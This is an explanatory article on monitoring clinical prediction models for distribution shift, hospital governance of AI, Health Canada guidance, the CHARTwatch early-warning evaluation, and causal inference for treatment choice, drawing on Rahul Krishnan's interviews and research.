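The main limit of both methods is that they work without labels, and Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift identifiable that way. The monitor receives only the patients' records and the predictions calculated from them. If the relationship between records and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes while the distribution of records, P(X), stays the same, the monitor's inputs look the same as before.

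Neither Detectron nor D3M could detect the new treatment in the earlier example, except by a chance false alarm. A change in the standard of care, which Krishnan warned about in his CTV News interview, could therefore go unnoticed unless it also changed what hospitals record. Nguyen and colleagues' proofs assume that the relation between records and outcomes stays the same.

Other groups' methods can have this limit too. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how well a model is performing instead of only raising an alarm. That would tell a hospital more about how serious a problem is, but the title indicates that the method is for covariate shift.

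A monitor can also miss a harmful covariate shift, particularly if the original model, f, is poor. D3M considers alternative models that are about as accurate as f on familiar patients. In effect, it compares their highest disagreement with f on familiar patients, ε_p, with their highest disagreement with f on new patients, ε_q. It can reliably detect a harmful shift only if ε_q is larger than ε_p.

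Suppose f is wrong about 20% of familiar patients. An alternative that is wrong about a different 20% will disagree with f on 40% of them. If no alternative disagrees with f on more than 40% of the new patients, D3M probably won't raise an alarm, even if f is now wrong about 30% of them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that larger batches don't solve this problem, but a more accurate model can. If f is wrong about only 2% of familiar patients, ε_p is at most 4%, and extra disagreement is much easier to detect.

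Nguyen and colleagues' formal definition of harm counts wrong yes-or-no predictions, but many hospitals use risk scores. In the earlier example, where more older patients arrived, a model that predicts survival whenever the risk is below 50% would be wrong about every death. It would make 36 mistakes per 1,000 patients before the change and 60 after it, so by the formal definition it has deteriorated, even though its risk scores are as good as before. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that a patient's record fully determines the outcome, which is rarely true in medicine.

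Ginsberg and colleagues warn against "blind trust" in monitors such as Detectron and point out that an alarm can also do harm. If Detectron indicates that a model from hospital A is safe to use at hospitals B and C but not at D, patients at D may receive worse care because their hospital goes without it. In one of their tests, Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities received photographs of people with darker skin. The alarm was useful, but it would not by itself give those people a model that works for them. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore argue that developers should still rely mainly on collecting more diverse data to make models reliable.

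## What does he say a hospital needs before it relies on a model?

An alarm from a monitor is useful only if someone at the hospital can judge it and do something about the model. In his interviews, Krishnan talks less about monitors than about the people, software and rules around a model. He doesn't list his conditions, but six come up in those from 2022 and 2023.

| Condition | What he said about it | Source |
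|---|---|---|
| Testing and validation | He could imagine robot doctors if models pass both | Toronto Life, 2 May 2023 |
| A responsible human | A doctor would still give the final diagnosis, and hospitals are liable for the outcome | Toronto Life, 2 May 2023 |
| Equal quality | Predictions should be equally good across patient subgroups | Krishnan, Radical Ventures interview, about June 2022 |
| Little distraction | Clinicians won't want a tool that distracts them more than it helps | Radical Ventures interview, about June 2022 |
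| A working update loop | Using a model in practice takes good engineering, a helpful interface and a built-in way to update it | Radical Ventures interview, about June 2022 |
| Regulation | Rules for health care had been "playing catch-up" | CTV News, about 24 April 2023 |

Krishnan's remark about doctors was more a description than a demand. He gave Toronto Life the example of a pathologist who counts plasma cells in a magnified tumour sample. An AI tool could do the counting and speed up the diagnosis, but a doctor would still decide, because patients expect a human to treat them and the hospital is liable. Both reasons would hold even if the doctor were no more accurate than the tool.

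He made the point about equal quality while discussing language models, though he also said his lab was studying how to make risk scores fair across subgroups. He didn't define equal quality, and the definition matters because a model can be equally accurate for two groups but make different mistakes in each. In an invented example, a model predicts which patients will die in two groups of 100, and ten patients in each group die. In the first group, the model misses five of the deaths and makes no other mistakes. In the second, it predicts all ten deaths but also predicts that five survivors will die. It is right for 95% of patients in each group, but a hospital relying on it would overlook half the dying patients in the first group and none in the second.

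Krishnan also told Radical Ventures that hospitals lack good software and hardware for extracting data from separate clinical systems, training models and testing them in sandboxes, which are environments kept apart from patient care. A hospital without these tools may learn that its model is failing and have no quick way to replace it.

He doesn't give a number for any of his conditions, such as how accurate a model should be or how many false alarms staff can tolerate. He also doesn't say what kind of study counts as validation.

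### Regulation since 2023

When Krishnan told CTV News that regulation had to catch up, Health Canada, the federal department that licenses medical devices, had not yet published its guidance on devices that use machine learning. It issued a draft later that year and the final version, *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), in February 2025. According to Chen (2026), a later version is dated 1 April 2026.

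According to Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance sets out what manufacturers should provide to show that a device is safe and effective. NSF, a standards and certification organisation, lists data quality, validation, bias, transparency and performance monitoring among the guidance's subjects. Chen adds that manufacturers should check performance across sex, gender, age and ethnicity, which is close to what Krishnan asked for.

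The guidance also covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it intends to change a model, for example by retraining it every year on recent patients. If Health Canada authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes after the device is on the market without a new approval for each one. This matters for Krishnan's update loop, because retraining a model quickly is of little use if every new version has to wait for approval.

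But the guidance is non-binding and creates no new obligations, according to RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), although Health Canada can attach terms and conditions to a device's licence. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the department's head of digital health considers monitoring after sale crucial. Regulators have therefore moved some way towards what Krishnan wanted, mainly in what they expect of manufacturers. A hospital still has to decide who will monitor the model once it is in use.

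### Who answers an alarm about the model?

Nguyen and colleagues, who include Krishnan, suggest fitting D3M into a hospital's existing system for overseeing its models. The hospital would log D3M's alarms, and a model governance committee or clinical data stewards, who look after the quality of the hospital's data, would review the log periodically. The reviewers could retrain the model, audit its performance more closely or set up a shadow deployment, in which a model makes predictions that staff don't act on. Nguyen and colleagues see having this choice of responses as an advantage over software that adapts the model automatically.

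They let the hospital choose how many patients are in each batch. Small batches can give earlier warnings, but staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them. The timing of reviews matters just as much. If a committee met only once a month to review a model that predicts death within 14 days, it would lose most of the benefit of monitoring without outcomes, because many outcomes would already be known by the time it saw the alarm.

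T-CAIREM released a more general answer, a free governance framework for hospitals, on 26 October 2026. All 15 members of the Toronto Academic Health Science Network contributed to it. It covers an AI system from evaluation and purchase through monitoring to retirement, and co-author Abhishek Moturu said it offers "defined responsibilities, approval processes, and tools for managing risk". On that description, a hospital would decide who must respond to an alarm before it started using the model, but the person or committee could differ between hospitals. T-CAIREM identifies Moturu and its director, Muhammad Mamdani, as co-authors, so the framework is not evidence of Krishnan's own views.

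The Vector Institute gives similar advice in its *Health AI Implementation Toolkit*. In the toolkit's last stage, hospitals monitor a model's performance and changes in its data, then decide whether to keep or retire it.

Hospitals can also buy monitoring software. Signal 1, the company linked to Radical Ventures, sells a platform that displays each model's performance and alerts users when it falls below a set level, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025). Users can then examine the raw data and try to fix or retrain the model. Nichols (2026) reported in June that New York's Mount Sinai Health System would use the platform to monitor its AI. If the platform measures performance against actual outcomes, it can detect changes in P(Y|X) that D3M would miss, but only after those outcomes are known.

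### CHARTwatch, a Toronto example

When Toronto Life asked Krishnan whether any Toronto hospitals already used AI, he named CHARTwatch, which warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Every hour, it uses the hospital's records to predict whether each general medicine patient will die or need intensive care. In *AI versus physicians*, from the Canadian Medical Association Journal's CMAJ Podcasts, Amol Verma, the physician who led CHARTwatch's development, describes how the team tried to make it useful without distracting staff.

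When a patient becomes high-risk, CHARTwatch pages the medical team and the charge nurse, who follow a set care pathway. It doesn't page them again about the same patient for 48 hours, and it sends no alert for someone who has just left intensive care. Charge nurses also get an email at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., when they assign patients for the next shift, so they can avoid giving one nurse several high-risk patients. CHARTwatch doesn't alert intensive care directly because the staff there said they couldn't handle so many false alarms. Only about one in three patients who trigger an alert goes on to die or need intensive care.

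Verma's team also compared an earlier version of the model with clinicians. For four months, a research assistant asked doctors and nurses which patients they expected to deteriorate. The model was about as accurate as the staff overall, better at predicting transfers to intensive care and worse at predicting deaths. Combining its predictions with the clinicians' identified 16% more deterioration than the clinicians did alone, without adding false alarms. This supports keeping a doctor involved because doctors and models make different mistakes, a reason Krishnan didn't give Toronto Life.

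Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTwatch in use. They compared general medicine admissions from before its introduction (November 2016 to June 2020) and after it (November 2020 to June 2022), 13,649 in all. They did the same for 8,470 admissions to heart, lung and kidney units that didn't receive its alerts. The main outcome was death in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care. The team also calculated predictions for patients who never had alerts, so it could compare those who would have triggered one.

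| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| General medicine, high-risk | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Comparison units | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| Comparison units, high-risk | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

A relative risk of 0.74 means the risk of death was 26% lower in the later period. It fell by half a percentage point, or one fewer death for every 200 admissions. Deaths also fell slightly in the comparison units, so some of the improvement may not have been due to CHARTwatch. When Verma and colleagues adjusted for this, the relative risk was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24. The data are therefore compatible with CHARTwatch halving the risk of death, having no effect on it, or raising it somewhat.

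The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast that appraises research, raises further doubts. The main result would have lost statistical significance if only seven patients had had different outcomes. The later period also fell during the pandemic, when there were almost no flu admissions, and staff may have acted differently because they knew about the study. Four of the researchers co-invented CHARTwatch and may acquire minority interests in Signal 1, the company that bought it. The podcast's guest reviewer was himself the director of AI commercialisation at Unity Health Toronto, the network that runs St. Michael's. The title of Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) attributes the fall in deaths to the tool, but a before-and-after study cannot establish that the tool caused it.

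The evidence is stronger for another early warning system, which uses machine learning to process nurses' notes in real time. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A 2026 study at the US network RWJBarnabas Health tested the approach the Toronto team had rejected, in which high scores automatically alert an emergency response team. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that mortality was 18% lower. However, Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes this as an association and notes that the team was also called out more often.

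These results make it more plausible that CHARTwatch works, but each study tested a particular model together with a particular response. CHARTwatch came with a new care pathway, and Verma said the tool was in some ways a "little wedge" for standardising care. A hospital that installed only the model might not get the same benefit.

### Predicting risk is not the same as choosing treatment

To evaluate CHARTwatch, Verma and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without it. Doctors face a similar question whenever they choose a treatment. Krishnan told Radical Ventures that he wanted to build software for oncologists who are deciding whether to give a patient radiation therapy after a relapse. They need to know how radiation would change the patient's chance of surviving without the cancer getting worse. A risk score estimates only what usually happens to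 similar patients under the hospital's current practice, so it doesn't answer that question.

In an invented example, 200 patients have relapsed, half of them mildly and half severely. Doctors give radiation to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones. The table shows how many patients' cancers get worse within a year.

| Relapse | With radiation | Without radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
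| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All patients | 42 of 100 (42%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Radiation helps both groups, but patients who receive it do worse overall because most of them were already sicker. A risk score that includes treatment but not the severity of the relapse will predict a 42% risk with radiation and 30% without it. Both numbers are correct as predictions, and a test on new patients treated in the same way would confirm them. But an oncologist who used them to choose treatments would stop giving radiation, and the number of patients whose cancers got worse would rise from 72 to 90. If everyone received radiation, it would fall to 60.

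Causal inference estimates what would happen if doctors changed the treatment. Here it would compare patients whose relapses were equally severe, then average the results over the whole population:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_s P(s) × P(Y | T = t, S = s)

Y is the cancer getting worse, T is the treatment and S is severity. The term do(T = t) means that every patient receives treatment t, whatever their doctors would have chosen. Half the patients are in each severity group, so the risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% with radiation and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45% without it.

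The calculation works only if the records include severity and any other factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors also avoid radiation for frail patients and the records omit frailty, the answer may still be wrong, however many patients there are. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns treatment at random, but trials often have fewer patients and exclude many who are old or have several illnesses. Krishnan told Radical Ventures that his lab was using both hospital data and trial data.

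Even a score that includes severity doesn't show who should be treated first. If a third group had a 90% risk with or without radiation, the score would rank them highest, although radiation would not help them.

Krishnan's group has since built what his University of Toronto homepage calls the first "causal foundation models". These are large models, trained in advance, that can estimate a treatment's effect from a new dataset without further training. One of them, IV-ICL, gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number, which avoids false precision when the data can't determine the exact effect.

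### Language models and robot doctors

Before ChatGPT came out, Krishnan told Radical Ventures that large language models were one of the areas he was most excited about, but that progress would have to be "measured, benchmarked and carefully tracked". By the time of his CTV News interview in April 2023, Microsoft had announced plans to build OpenAI's language models into Epic, software that many North American hospitals use for patient records. Krishnan said the decision would obviously have consequences and that he wanted to study them.

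Krishnan gave Toronto Life the example of a doctor who moves to a new hospital and spends hours reading notes about unfamiliar patients. A language model might reduce the notes to one page. Such models already existed, so he planned to use the Amazon award to ask how well they worked, how to improve them and "how can we make sure they stay up to date?" A summary could go wrong in the same way as a risk score, for instance by leaving out a detail that a new treatment has made important.

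He now writes on his homepage that using language models reliably in health requires new ways to "ensure their outputs can be trusted in high-stakes settings". He also lists AMG-RAG, a system that answers medical questions as knowledge changes. He is therefore still concerned with keeping models up to date, though the homepage describes research goals and sets no standard that a hospital could apply.

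Krishnan told Toronto Life that patients shouldn't expect diagnoses from ChatGPT within a few years, because AI was entering health care through long-term studies. He thought an assistant that writes first drafts of pathology reports was already possible. He said AI could also take over some administrative work and reduce burnout, but "no amount of AI" could fix Canada's shortage of health professionals.

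His prediction of robot doctors within ten years, or by about 2033, is much bolder. He offered it lightly, adding "we'll see if it happens!", and had already said that he'd stopped trying to predict where the field would go. He argued that medicine usually changes slowly but had adopted telemedicine very quickly during the pandemic. That is weak support, since telemedicine changed how patients met their doctors but left the doctors in charge. A robot doctor would also have to overcome patients' wish for a human and the hospital's liability, two obstacles he had named himself.

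The interview took place the day after news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Krishnan said he shared some of Hinton's concerns, including job losses and misinformation, such as a fake recording of a health minister promoting celery as a cure for cancer. He thought limiting such harms would take global coordination, but doubted that an open letter calling for a six-month pause would work "when there's a monetary incentive to keep going". He wanted to prevent misuse that could hurt people without stopping development entirely.
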